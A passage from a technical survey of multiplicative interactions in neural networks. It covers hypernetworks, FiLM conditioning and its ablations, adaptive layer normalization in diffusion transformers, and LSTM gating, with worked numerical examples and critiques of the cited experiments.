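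Tang and Townsend extend their result to gated layers, but the two networks they compare use the same multiplication and differ only in the activation inside the gate. The extension therefore shows that a gate does not make up for a less expressive activation, but does not measure what the multiplication contributes.

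## Hypernetworks, where one network generates another's weights

In a hypernetwork, one network, the generator, uses the context z to compute the weight matrices of the main network, which then processes the input x as usual. Jayakumar and colleagues point out that the simplest hypernetwork, in which both networks are affine, is exactly the multiplicative layer.

### The affine case, step by step

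Let the main network be a single affine layer, y = W′x + b′. The generator has to supply every entry of the p × n matrix W′ and of the bias b′. If it is affine, it computes each of these numbers as a weighted sum of the context entries plus a constant:

W′ₖⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢWᵢⱼₖ + Vₖⱼ and b′ₖ = Σᵢ zᵢUᵢₖ + bₖ,

or in short W′ = zᵀW + V and b′ = zᵀU + b. Substituting both into the main network gives

y = (zᵀW + V)x + zᵀU + b = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b,

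which is the multiplicative layer term by term. The substitution also works in reverse, since any choice of W, U, V and b defines an affine generator. The two designs therefore have the same hypothesis space and the same number of parameters, p(m + 1)(n + 1). The third-order tensor is simply the generator's weight matrix, rearranged into three indices. The sample code that Jayakumar and colleagues provide works this way: it applies an ordinary linear layer to z, reshapes the result into a matrix and multiplies x by it.

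As an example, suppose x has two entries and there are two tasks, returning x unchanged and swapping its entries. Set V, U and b to zero, and let the tensor hold one matrix for each context entry:

M₁ = [1 0; 0 1] and M₂ = [0 1; 1 0].

Given the context z = (1, 0), the hypernetwork generates M₁, which maps x = (6, 2) to (6, 2). Given z = (0, 1), it generates M₂, which maps x to (2, 6). A concatenation layer cannot perform both tasks, because the change from the first output to the second, (x₂ − x₁, x₁ − x₂), depends on x.

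With z = (0.5, 0.5), the generator averages the two matrices, so every entry of W′ is ½ and the output is (4, 4). For an affine main network, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the outputs. The averaged matrix performs neither task, and no later layer can recover from (4, 4) which entry of x was larger.

When the context is one-hot (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere), the tensor is a lookup table with one matrix per task. Multi-headed networks, which put a separate output layer for each task on top of shared layers, have the same structure, so choosing a head is a multiplicative interaction with a one-hot context. A shorter context forces tasks to share weights. With 30 tasks and a context of 10 entries, for example, each task's matrix is a weighted sum of the same 10 matrices, plus the constant V.

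### When either network is nonlinear

Most generators have several layers with nonlinearities between them, but the last layer is usually linear. The earlier layers then compute an embedding e(z) of the context, so the generated layer is still affine in x but no longer in z. The last layer's weights define a set of matrices, which the generator mixes in proportions given by e(z).

A main network with two generated layers is not bilinear in its input x and the context z, even if neither network has an activation function, because the second generated matrix multiplies the first. If x is a single number and both generated weights equal z, the output is z · z · x = z²x, so doubling z quadruples the output. With L generated layers, the output has degree up to L in z. With a ReLU between the two layers, the output becomes z · relu(zx), which is not linear in x either. At x = 1, it equals 0, 1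 and 4 for z = −1, 1 and 2. Before its activation, each generated layer is still affine in the context and in the layer's input when the other is fixed, but from the second layer on, that input also depends on the context.

The same issue arises with low-rank adapters, which fine-tune language models by training few parameters. An adapter keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, a generator outputs 65,536 numbers instead of 16,777,216. If it produces both A and B as linear functions of z, the layer computes W₀x + B(z)A(z)x, which is quadratic in the context z. If A is fixed and the generator produces only B, the added term is bilinear in z and x.

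### Why Ha, Dai and Le generated weights

*HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) introduced the name, but was mainly about sharing weights rather than combining two signals. Ha and colleagues took the idea from evolutionary computing, where researchers evolve a small network to generate millions of weights because searching over them directly is hard. They instead trained both networks together by gradient descent. They also credit Schmidhuber's "fast weights" of the early 1990s, in which one network produces context-dependent changes to another's weights.

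"HyperNetworks" describes hypernetworks as a compromise between two extremes of weight sharing. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, while a convolutional network (which processes images by sliding small filters, or kernels, across them) has separate weights in every layer. A hypernetwork can generate weights that are similar across steps or layers but not identical.

"HyperNetworks" uses a static hypernetwork to generate the kernels of a convolutional network. Its context is a learned vector for each layer, which does not depend on the image. The generator has two linear layers, and the second is shared across all the input channels of a kernel. In a test on handwritten digits, this design produced a kernel of 12,544 weights from a context of 4 numbers, using 4,240 generator parameters. A generator with one linear layer would have needed 50,176 weights, four times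 as many as the kernel. The network classified 99.24% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.28% with an ordinary kernel.

After training, the contexts of a static hypernetwork are constants, so engineers could compute the kernels once, store them and discard the generator, leaving an ordinary convolutional network. The static version therefore never multiplies two signals that vary with the data. It also restricts what the network can represent, because it allows only kernels that the generator can produce.

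Ha and colleagues measured how this restriction affects error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Generating 36 layers of kernels reduced one network from 0.563 million parameters to 0.097 million and raised its error from 6.73% to 8.02%. A wider version shrank from 2.236 million to 0.148 million, and its error rose from 5.66% to 7.23%. These results show how well the weights compress, but without an ordinary network of only 0.1 million parameters for comparison, they don't show whether generating weights is better than training a smaller network.

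Their dynamic hypernetwork does combine varying signals. At each step, a small recurrent network reads the current input and the main network's state h, and outputs a short context from which a linear map generates the main network's weights for that step. Ha and colleagues first wrote this with a full tensor, but found that it took too much memory, because a context of N entries requires N copies of each weight matrix. They settled on a single matrix whose rows the context rescales:

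W(z)h = d(z) ⊙ (W₀h), with d(z) linear in z.

For 1,000 units and a context of 4 entries, this reduces the number of weights for one recurrent matrix from 4,000,000 to 1,004,000. The result is a low-rank tensor, in which the context only scales each output of a fixed matrix. Jayakumar and colleagues list hypernetworks under full tensors in their taxonomy, but the version that Ha and colleagues tested on sequences works more like a gate.

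"HyperNetworks" applied this scheme to an LSTM and called the result a HyperLSTM. The paper measured how many bits each model needed to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, where fewer bits are better.

| Model | Bits per character | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 1,000 units | 1.312 | 4.25 million |
| LSTM, 1,250 units | 1.306 | 6.57 million |
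| LSTM, two layers of 1,000 units | 1.281 | 12.26 million |
| LSTM with layer normalization | 1.267 | 4.26 million |
| HyperLSTM, 1,000 units | 1.265 | 4.91 million |
| HyperLSTM with layer normalization | 1.250 | 4.92 million |

Comparison with the larger LSTMs shows that added parameters do not explain the HyperLSTM's gain. Adding 2.3 million parameters to the LSTM as extra units improved the score by 0.006, while the HyperLSTM improved it by 0.047 with 0.66 million more. The result was similar on a larger collection of Wikipedia text, where a HyperLSTM with 18.71 million parameters scored 1.391 and an LSTM with 18.06 million scored 1.461.

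However, layer normalization achieved almost the same gain on the Penn Treebank with almost no extra parameters. It subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so it also scales signals according to the data, but by a fixed formula. Ha and colleagues found that layer normalization reduced saturation (units stuck near their extreme values), whereas the HyperLSTM was saturated most of the time. On a task of predicting pen strokes in handwriting, the HyperLSTM beat the normalized LSTM, with a log-loss of −1,162 against −1,096 (lower is better), and adding normalization to the HyperLSTM worsened its score to −1,067. Data-dependent scaling clearly helps these recurrent networks, but on text, learning the scaling was barely better than using a standard formula.

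### Generated weights against an added input

Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks*, ask whether generating weights has a provable advantage over the simpler embedding method, which gives the context z to a fixed network. In the embedding method, a network e turns z into a vector, and a second network q receives that vector concatenated with x. In a hypernetwork, a generator f instead supplies all the weights of a main network g. Galanti and Wolf observe that the embedding method is a restricted hypernetwork. The first layer of q computes Ax + Be(z) + b, so the context generates only that layer's bias.

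They assume that x has m₁ entries and z has m₂, all between −1 and 1, and that the target function has bounded derivatives up to order r. They ask how the number of parameters grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. The last column below shows their rates for m₁ = m₂ = 2, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

| What is counted | Growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any one network that must fit all such functions of x and z | at least ε^(−(m₁+m₂)/r) | 10,000 |
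| q, with an embedding of fixed length (r = 1) | at least ε^(−(m₁+m₂)) | 10,000 |
| q, with an embedding of any length (r = 1) | at least ε^(−min(m₁+m₂, 2m₁)) | 10,000 |
| g, for any such function | at most ε^(−m₁/r) | 100 |
| The whole hypernetwork, for structured functions | at most ε^(−m₁/r) + ε^(−m₂/r) | 200 |

g can be small because, once z is fixed, the target is a function of x alone, and a network of size ε^(−m₁/r) can approximate any such function. Galanti and Wolf prove that suitable weights for this network can vary continuously with z, so a large enough generator can approximate the map from z to these weights.

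The proofs need several assumptions. The activation's derivative must be integrable and of bounded variation, which holds for tanh, the sigmoid and a ReLU clipped at some maximum, but not for the plain ReLU, whose derivative stays at 1 for all positive inputs. The bounds on q also require e and q to have limited weight norms, which restricts how sharply their outputs can change with their inputs. Galanti and Wolf also assume that each target has a unique best approximation within a given architecture. They say this assumption is not strictly necessary but greatly simplifies the proofs. They support it with an experiment in which two networks trained from different starting weights ended up closer to each other than to the target.

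The first four rows of the table leave out most of the hypernetwork. The generator f can be as large as necessary, and training adjusts only its parameters, since g has none of its own. A small g does not make the hypernetwork small, but it is useful when the same context applies to many inputs, because the system runs f once and g many times.

The bound for embeddings of any length also depends on how one counts parameters. In one of the proof's two cases, q has on the order of ε^(−2m₁) parameters because its first layer and the embedding each have on the order of ε^(−m₁) entries, and a fully connected layer has a weight for every pair of entries. If most of these weights could be zero, counting only the non-zero ones would give a smaller number.

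The last row counts all the hypernetwork's parameters, but it applies only to targets with a special structure. Good weights for g must equal a fixed matrix times a vector of w smooth features of z, where w is small. The generator then needs w small networks, one for each feature, and a matrix with w entries for each weight of g. Galanti and Wolf argue that this assumption is common in practice, and conclude that for such targets a hypernetwork needs far fewer parameters than an ordinary network.

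This conclusion rests on bounds for different problems. The lower bound for ordinary networks applies to an architecture that must fit every smooth function, while the upper bound for hypernetworks applies only to structured ones. On a structured target, an ordinary network can imitate the hypernetwork by computing the same w features of z and forming the same weights from them. To apply each weight it must multiply two computed numbers, which Yarotsky's construction does with on the order of log(1/ε) ReLU units. (A clipped ReLU, which the theorem covers, also works as long as the signals stay below the clipping level.) The ordinary network therefore needs more non-zero weights by a factor of at most order log(1/ε), not a power of 1/ε, so the provable saving in parameters is modest, as it is for single products.

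The theorems also don't establish that training finds these solutions, as Galanti and Wolf acknowledge. They offer experiments as evidence that it does. In one, the target was the dot product of x with a function of z, where both vectors had 1,000 entries. The main networks each had one hidden layer of ten units. With a three-layer generator, the hypernetwork had about 1.11 million trainable parameters, and the embedding method had about 1.22 million. The hypernetwork had the lower error at depths of three layers or more. It improved as the generator became deeper, whereas the embedding method did not improve with a deeper e.

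The narrow main network can explain this result, but extra parameters cannot. Ten hidden units compute ten fixed weighted sums of x, and the embedding only shifts them. However large e becomes, q never receives more than ten numbers about x. The target depends on a different weighted sum for each context, and the hypernetwork can generate new sums for each one.

Galanti and Wolf found the same pattern with real images. The networks took an image and a rotated copy as input and predicted the angle of rotation, again with ten hidden units in the main network. The generator and the embedding network had the same architecture, and q had about ten times as many parameters as g, yet the hypernetwork performed much better. These experiments are good evidence for generated weights when the main network is small, but they do not test a main network wide enough to approximate the products itself.

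### The 2020 experiments of Jayakumar and colleagues

In each of four settings, Jayakumar and colleagues replaced an additive layer in an existing design with a multiplicative one. The simplest setting was a regression problem with 20, 40 or 60 tasks. Half the tasks were straight lines, ax + b, and half were waves, a sin(10x) + b, with a and b drawn at random for each task. They compared a multiplicative output layer with an MLP that received the task label as an extra input and with a multi-headed MLP. The multiplicative model learned faster and reached a lower error than both, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks.

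The multiplicative model's lead does not come from its size. From the layer widths in the appendix, it has 2,341 parameters for 60 tasks, while the MLP with the label has 2,521 and the multi-headed MLP has 2,530. Its lead over separate heads does not come from a larger hypothesis space either, because its output for each task is a weighted sum of 20 shared features plus a constant, and separate heads on those features could compute the same sums. The difference probably comes from training, perhaps because every task's data helps to adjust the shared tensor, while each head learns only from its own task. The experiment also suits multiplication unusually well, since each target is a task-specific scale times a function of x. The reported errors are on training data.

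DMLab-30 is a much larger test, a set of 30 video-game-like levels in which an agent sees a 3D world in first person and has to navigate, remember or play laser tag. The baseline agent used an LSTM with 256 units, followed by linear layers, or heads, that chose actions and estimated future reward. Giving each level its own heads improved performance, and a multiplicative layer with an embedding of the level's label as context improved it further. Selecting heads by level is already multiplicative, so the second comparison is between two kinds of context and doesn't test multiplication against addition.

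The label was unnecessary, because a context computed from the LSTM's own state, c = relu(MLP(h)), worked as well or better. The generated weights were all the same at the start of a level, then separated into clusters by level as the agent gathered information. The agent reached 73% of human performance, with the score on each level capped at 100%. This equalled the best previous result, from PopArt, which uses a separate value estimate for each task and adjusts for differences in reward size.

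This version of the agent also has nonlinear layers between the LSTM and its outputs that the baseline lacks. An additive control would keep those layers but replace the product with an ordinary linear layer that takes both h and c as input. Jayakumar and colleagues did not report such a control, so their result is evidence for the whole module rather than for multiplication alone.

The third setting was neural processes, models that see a few points of an unknown function and predict its value elsewhere. An encoder summarizes the observed points as a vector z, and a decoder combines z with each new position x. The functions came from a random process and varied widely in smoothness. A decoder with a multiplicative final layer predicted better than one that concatenated x and z, and better than one that fed z into every layer. Because the second baseline gives every layer direct access to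 z, losing information about z within the decoder can't alone explain the multiplicative decoder's advantage.

Jayakumar and colleagues tested language modelling on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. They started with a single-layer LSTM, made its output layer multiplicative using the 32-entry context described earlier, and then added a diagonal multiplicative layer at the input.

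| Model | Test perplexity | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM baseline | 36.7 | 88 million |
| With multiplicative output layer | 33.7 | 105 million |
| With multiplicative input and output layers | 30.3 | 110 million |
| Transformer-XL | 18.3 | 257 million |

Nearly all of the first 17 million extra parameters are in the tensor, which has 32 × 2,048 × 256 = 16,777,216 entries. The diagonal layer at the input added only about 5 million more, but it reduced perplexity by 3.4 points, compared with 3.0 for the tensor. This suggests that the full tensor was not the most parameter-efficient choice here, and Jayakumar and colleagues concede that they did not optimize the parameter count.

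In this case they did control for size. Adding 1,000 hidden units to the LSTM takes about as many parameters as the two multiplicative layers, roughly 20 million, but improved perplexity by only 1 point instead of 6. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the new layers do more than add capacity, although widening an LSTM is only one way to use 20 million parameters. The control also lacks the extra ReLU path that produces the context, so it does not isolate the effect of the multiplication.

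The baseline was somewhat weak as well. An earlier LSTM with the same 88 million parameters had reached 34.3 on the test set. Compared with that LSTM, the advantage of the multiplicative output layer shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.6, and that of the full model from 6.4 to 4.0. Transformer-XL, an early transformer language model with more than twice as many parameters, had already scored far better than all of them. Jayakumar and colleagues left combining their layers with transformers to future work.

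### A classifier for every set of available features

A more recent hypernetwork handles a problem with too many contexts for a lookup table. In dynamic feature selection, a system acquires the features of each case one at a time, as a doctor orders tests, and must be able to predict from whatever it has. With 20 features there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible subsets, and each may need a different classifier. The usual solution is a single network that takes the known values and a mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which features are present.

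Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection*, instead generate a classifier from the mask. They justify this with Galanti and Wolf's bounds, treating the mask as the context, so m₁ and m₂ both equal the number of features. The bounds fit this problem only loosely because they exclude the generator's size and concern targets that vary smoothly over a continuous range of contexts, whereas a mask has finitely many values.

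An affine generator would be too simple for this task because it would add a fixed correction to a fixed set of weights for each feature present, regardless of which other features were there. Suppose three instruments measure the same quantity equally well, and the classifier needs the average of the available readings. The weight on the first instrument should be 1 when it is alone, ½ when one other is present and ⅓ when both are. An affine generator that gets the first two cases right subtracts ½ for each additional instrument, so it gives a weight of 0 in the third. This limitation comes from bilinearity in the mask and the features, and Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues avoid it by passing the mask through an attention-based network before generating weights.

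They give a different reason for this encoder. There is a limit to how fast a trained generator's output can change with its input, so it cannot produce very different classifiers for similar contexts. Two masks that differ in one entry are equally close whether the missing feature is crucial or redundant. The encoder can learn to place feature subsets close together when they need similar classifiers, so the generator's smoothness helps it handle new subsets.

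Training such a system is also harder than training a single network. The encoder has a learned vector for each absent feature, because if it represented only the features present, the size of its output would grow with their number and distort the generated weights. Gradients from different subsets of features can cancel each other out early on, so training begins with only a few masks in each batch.

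The resulting system ranked first or second against existing methods on synthetic, tabular and image data, and it generalized better to subsets not used in training. These benchmarks compare complete systems, so the results reflect the encoder and training schedule as well as the generated weights.

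## FiLM, where a context scales and shifts each feature

A hypernetwork that generates a full weight matrix has to output a number for every weight. Feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM, generates only a scale and a shift for each feature. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, define the layer as

FiLM(x, z) = γ(z) ⊙ x + β(z),

where x is a vector of features and z is the context. A second network, the FiLM generator, computes the scales γ and the shifts β from z.

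### From the multiplicative layer to FiLM

The multiplicative layer multiplies x by the generated matrix zᵀW + V and adds the generated bias zᵀU + b. If that matrix is diagonal for every z, only the weights with j = k remain, and the k-th output becomes

(Σᵢ zᵢWᵢₖₖ + Vₖₖ)xₖ + Σᵢ zᵢUᵢₖ + bₖ.

The part in brackets is the scale γₖ(z) and the rest is the shift βₖ(z). FiLM with an affine generator is therefore exactly the diagonal form, including the linear terms and bias.

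Perez and colleagues have the generator output Δγ and set γ = 1 + Δγ, which is equivalent to starting V at the identity matrix. A generator's outputs usually start near zero, and using them directly as scales would shrink the features and their gradients to near zero. But adding the 1 made no significant difference in their experiments.

Suppose there are three features, x = (5, 3, 4), the context is a single number z, and Δγ = z · (−1, 1, −2). With z = 0, all three scales are 1 and the features pass unchanged. With z = 1, the scales are (0, 2, −1), and with zero shifts the output is (0, 6, −4). The context has switched off the first feature, doubled the second and flipped the sign of the third. If a ReLU follows, it passes the flipped feature only where the original value was negative. A shift changes the threshold for passing the ReLU. With a shift of −5, the second feature becomes 2 ·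 3 − 5 = 1, and the ReLU passes it only when its original value exceeds 2.5.

### One scale per channel

As noted earlier, whether FiLM belongs under scalar or diagonal forms in the taxonomy of Jayakumar and colleagues depends on what one takes x to be. The network of Perez and colleagues has 128 feature maps (a feature map is the grid of values that one feature takes across an image), each with 14 × 14 positions:

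- If x is one feature map, all its 196 entries get the same scale, so the matrix is a number times the identity.
- If x is the list of features at one position, its 128 entries get 128 different scales, so the matrix is diagonal.
- If x is the whole image, the matrix is diagonal with 25,088 entries, made up of 128 numbers repeated 196 times each.

The scale is the same at every position, so the number of generated values does not grow with the image's resolution. This also means the context cannot single out a region directly, but it can amplify a feature that is active only in that region. Perez and colleagues found that their network's final classifier mostly used positions near the objects that the question or its answer referred to.

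### Matrices of rank at most 2

Each output has its own matrix of weights, which is a slice of the weight tensor. With a constant 1 appended to both x and z, as before, this matrix can represent FiLM's shift as well as its scale. For the second output, γ₂x₂ + β₂, all but two rows of the matrix are zero. The row for x₂ holds the weights that generate γ₂, and the row for the constant appended to x holds the weights that generate β₂. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows, so it is at most 2 here, however long x and z are.

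Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made this observation in *Bilinear Representation for Language-Based Image Editing Using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, while building a system that edits pictures according to written descriptions. Their derivation has a small error. To write the shift as a product with x, they divide its weights by one of the entries of x, which makes the weights depend on the input. *Feature-wise transformations* (Dumoulin, Perez and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by appending the constant to x. Mao and colleagues also describe the matrices as sparse, but they generally aren't, because this version of FiLM applies a linear layer to x before scaling it. That fills each matrix with rows that are all multiples of one another, though the rank is still at most 2.

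This rank applies to each output separately. A FiLM layer with n features still computes n products when it scales them, one per feature, but each output uses only its own.

A diagonal form therefore cannot mix features in a way that depends on the context. It cannot return x₁ and x₂ unchanged in one context and swapped in another, as in the hypernetwork example, because its first output never receives x₂. Adding fixed linear layers before and after FiLM can solve this. The first layer computes the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂. FiLM keeps the sum and multiplies the difference by 1 or −1. The last layer then adds the two results and halves the total, which gives x₁ when the multiplier is 1 and x₂ when it is −1.

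Other pairs of tasks need more features. Suppose the second task is a quarter turn, which maps (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁). Two scaled features can't produce both this and the identity, because the turn would then have to stretch or flip some direction without rotating it, and a quarter turn rotates every direction. Three features are enough if the first layer computes x₁ + x₂, x₂ and x₁, and the last layer outputs the first scaled feature minus the second, and the first plus the third. Scales of (1, 1, −1) then return x unchanged, and scales of (0, 1, 1) turn it. FiLM between two fixed linear layers is the low-rank form, and each extra feature adds one product.

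Mao and colleagues replaced FiLM with low-rank layers that form 2, 64 or 256 products and let every output use all of them. They measured the inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes the generated images confidently and the images are varied. On pictures of clothing, FiLM scored 8.78 and the low-rank layers scored 9.30, 10.94 and 11.63. The 256-product layer was also best on birds (2.76 against 2.59) and flowers (6.26 against 4.83). If FiLM kept the image encoder's width of 512 features, it formed more products than any of these layers, so the gain may come from context-dependent mixing. But the evidence is weak, because the clothing scores have standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.3 and the inception score doesn't measure whether an edit matches its description.

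### Answering questions about pictures

Perez and colleagues tested FiLM on CLEVR, a dataset of 700,000 questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The questions involve several steps, such as counting the green objects that are the same size as a green metal block, and each has one of 28 one-word answers. A recurrent network with 4,096 units encodes the question, and an affine projection of its final state gives the scales and shifts for four blocks of the convolutional network that processes the image. Each block has 128 features, with one scale and one shift per feature, so the question influences the image network only through 4 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 numbers.

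FiLM answered 97.7% of the questions correctly, while people answered 92.6% correctly. A network that fed separate image and question vectors into an MLP reached 52.3%, and one that used the question to attend to parts of the image reached 76.6%. The best earlier method without extra supervision, a relation network that compares pairs of image positions, reached 95.5%. A system trained on 700,000 step-by-step programs for answering the questions reached 96.9%.

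These systems differ in many ways, so we can learn little about multiplication itself by comparing them. The ablations are more informative because Perez and colleagues retrained the same network with one part changed.

| Version of the network | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full FiLM | 97.4% ± 0.4 |
| No shift (β = 0) | 96.9% |
| No scaling (γ = 1) | 95.9% |
| Scale limited to between 0 and 1 (sigmoid) | 95.9% |
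| Scale limited to between −1 and 1 (tanh) | 96.3% |
| Scale limited to positive numbers (exponential) | 96.3% |
| FiLM in the first block only | 97.3% |
| No FiLM at all | 21.4% |

Without scaling, the context only adds a bias, which is equivalent to concatenation. That version still reached 95.9% accuracy, so the network can do most of this task without multiplying the two signals. A ReLU follows each FiLM layer, so a large negative shift can switch a feature off, as in the on-off switch built from ReLUs earlier. Still, removing the scaling raised the error rate from 2.6% to 4.1%, and limiting the scale to between 0 and 1, as most gates do, raised it just as much. Removing the shift had an effect about as large as the variation between runs.

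The network trained with both scales and shifts depended on its scales far more than one would expect from these numbers. When Perez and colleagues replaced every shift with its average over the training set, without retraining, accuracy fell by 1.0 point. Doing the same to the scales lowered it by 65.4 points. This is compatible with the earlier numbers because a network trained with shifts alone learns a different solution.

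A single FiLM layer worked almost as well as four. In *A Retrospective for "FiLM- Visual Reasoning with a General Conditioning Layer"*, Perez attributes FiLM's capacity to the layers after it, which can turn a simple rescaling into a complicated change. He also reports that FiLM overfitted badly until he regularized it heavily. He adds that MAC, a later network designed for multi-step reasoning, outperformed FiLM on CLEVR, especially with little training data.

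### What the scales and shifts revealed

Perez and colleagues plotted histograms of the scales and shifts that the generator produced for the validation questions. The scales ranged from −15 to 19, with a sharp peak at 0, so the generator often shut off whole feature maps and strongly amplified a few others. About 36% of the scales and 76% of the shifts were negative. A negative shift raises the threshold for passing the ReLU.

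Perez and colleagues also used t-SNE, which plots long vectors as points on a plane and tries to keep similar vectors close together. Each point represented the scales and shifts of one layer for one question, in a network with six FiLM layers. In the first layer, questions clustered by attribute, so asking for an object's color and asking whether two colors were equal gave similar values. In the last layer, they clustered by operation. Questions testing whether shapes, sizes or materials were equal were grouped together, and questions asking for a color were separated from those comparing colors. They take this as a sign that the network works from low-level to high-level functions. The pattern was less clear with fewer FiLM layers.

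Individual feature maps were sometimes easy to interpret. In *Feature-wise transformations*, Dumoulin and colleagues plotted scale against shift for 256 questions. For one feature map, questions about color formed their own cluster. Another separated questions about objects in front of something from questions about objects behind it, though its clusters did not match the types of question. A third separated questions about matte or rubber objects from questions about shiny or metallic ones. Because such patterns varied between feature maps and between tasks, Dumoulin and colleagues concluded that networks do not seem to use FiLM in a single way. All these results come from running the generator on questions, not from analyzing its weights.

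FiLM parameters can also be added and subtracted to handle new combinations of attributes. Perez and colleagues trained a network on scenes that contained no cyan cubes. To count cyan cubes, they took the parameters for counting cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes and subtracted those for brown spheres. The method applied to a third of the test questions, and accuracy on those rose from 71.5% to 80.7%. This result is as much about the question embeddings as about FiLM. The final projection from embeddings to parameters is affine and the coefficients 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1, so the same arithmetic on the embeddings would give identical parameters.

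### Adaptive normalization in diffusion transformers

FiLM's most prominent current use is in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of many steps. The context is the current step (the timestep) and a description of the desired image. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, introduced a transformer for this purpose, which divides the image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. Transformers normally follow layer normalization with a learned scale and shift for each feature. Peebles and Xie computed these from the context instead, a design called adaptive layer normalization, or AdaLN:

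AdaLN(h, c) = (1 + γ(c)) ⊙ LayerNorm(h) + β(c).

In the best version, the context also generates a third vector that scales each sublayer's output before the network adds that output to the residual stream. This vector starts at zero, so each block initially leaves its input unchanged.

After 400,000 training steps, this version had nearly half the FID (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better) of a network that received the context as two extra tokens. It also beat cross-attention, which lets the image tokens read from the context. Part of the gain comes from starting the third vector at zero, since the version without this initialization did significantly worse. The network with extra tokens also used about the same amount of computation but differed in size. The published dimensions imply that the layers that generate the scales and shifts add about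 223 million parameters across the largest model's 28 blocks.

*NEAT-POCKET* (2026), which presents a model for generating molecules, describes AdaLN as a standard way to give a transformer global context. *AnyPhoto* (2026) gives the same equation for the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, whose context combines the timestep with the text prompt. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that keeps the multiplication but drops the shift, as one of several measures to stabilize training.

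*Stable Audio 3* (2026) describes an audio generator that computes one set of scales, shifts and gates for all its blocks, to which each block adds its own learned constants. The context and features therefore interact through the same weights in every block, and only the constants, which don't depend on the context, differ. In the largest model of Peebles and Xie, this would reduce the 223 million parameters to about 8 million.

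Standard AdaLN applies the same scales to every token, which is a limitation when the context varies over space. In *One-Way Coupling via Patchwise Adaptive Normalization in Transformer Surrogates*, Gottlob, Thimonier and colleagues (2026) predict how physical systems evolve, such as sound waves in a material of uneven density. They generate separate scales and shifts for each patch from the material's properties there. The matrix applied to each token is still diagonal, but it differs between positions. Over long predictions, their method's error was at best 16% lower than that of alternatives with similar numbers of parameters, and at worst about equal.

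### Where the bilinear form ends

The FiLM network for CLEVR computes its scales and shifts as an affine function of the question embedding, but a nonlinear recurrent network computes that embedding from the words. Apart from its linear terms, the FiLM layer is therefore bilinear in the features and the embedding, but not in the features and the words. Some models compute the scales and shifts more simply. Perez notes that BigGAN, an image generator, uses a linear projection of a class embedding, and that its designers found no benefit from using an MLP.

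Peebles and Xie add the timestep and class embeddings, apply SiLU, an elementwise nonlinearity, and then use a linear layer to produce the scales. Without the SiLU, each scale would be a sum of one term for the timestep and one for the class, so changing the class would shift the scale by the same amount at every timestep. The SiLU lets the effect of the class depend on the timestep, and it also means the scaling is no longer bilinear in the features and the context.

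When the context is fixed, the scales are constants. In FLUX.1, for example, they depend only on the timestep and a single summary vector of the prompt, according to *DifFRACT* (2026), a study that traces computations in that model. Someone analyzing one prompt at one timestep could therefore treat the scales as ordinary weights. AdaLN would still not be linear in its input, because layer normalization divides by a standard deviation computed from the same features. Layer normalization maps both (1, 3) and (2, 6) to (−1, 1), so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged. The original FiLM network uses batch normalization, which divides by fixed numbers after training, so its FiLM layers remain affine in the features.

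## Gates in recurrent networks and transformer feedforward layers

Most gates pass through a sigmoid, which keeps them between 0 and 1, so they can weaken or block a signal but cannot amplify it or flip its sign. FiLM's scales can take any value, and the FiLM network for CLEVR lost some accuracy when they were limited to this range. The limit is useful in a recurrent network, because multiplying a stored number by a gate at every step cannot make it grow without bound.

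### One step of an LSTM

The LSTM (long short-term memory) carries two vectors from each step to the next, a memory c, called the cell, and an output h. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, give its standard equations. At step t, the network computes a forget gate f, an input gate i, an output gate o and a candidate g, which holds new content for the memory. Each is an affine function of the current input xₜ and the previous output hₜ₋₁, followed by a sigmoid for the gates and usually a tanh for the candidate. (Many versions also let the gates read the cell, through "peephole" connections.) The network then updates the cell and computes its output:

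cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Suppose the cell holds two numbers, cₜ₋₁ = (2, −1), and the network computes f = (0.98, 0.02), i = (0.05, 0.9) and g = (0.6, 0.5). Then

cₜ = (0.98 · 2 + 0.05 · 0.6, 0.02 · (−1) + 0.9 · 0.5) = (1.99, 0.43).

The first number barely changes because its forget gate is near 1 and its input gate is near 0. New content replaces the second number. With an output gate of 0.1 on the first number, the LSTM outputs only about 0.1 for it while the cell still holds 1.99, so the LSTM can store information for later use.

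Small differences in the forget gate compound over many steps. If nothing new enters the cell, a gate of 0.98 halves the memory in about 34 steps. After 100 steps it leaves 13%, while a gate of 0.999 leaves 90%. A gate of 0.5 leaves less than 0.1% after only 10 steps. During training, the gradient along the direct path from cell to cell shrinks by the same factors, so a forget gate near 1 also helps the network learn connections between distant steps.

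The original LSTM had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing f at 1. Later researchers added one so that the network could reset its memory on endless input. Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 training runs. No variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM, and the forget gate and the output's tanh were the most critical parts. A popular simplification, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), uses one gate u for both keeping and writing, with the update (1 − u) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + u ⊙ g.

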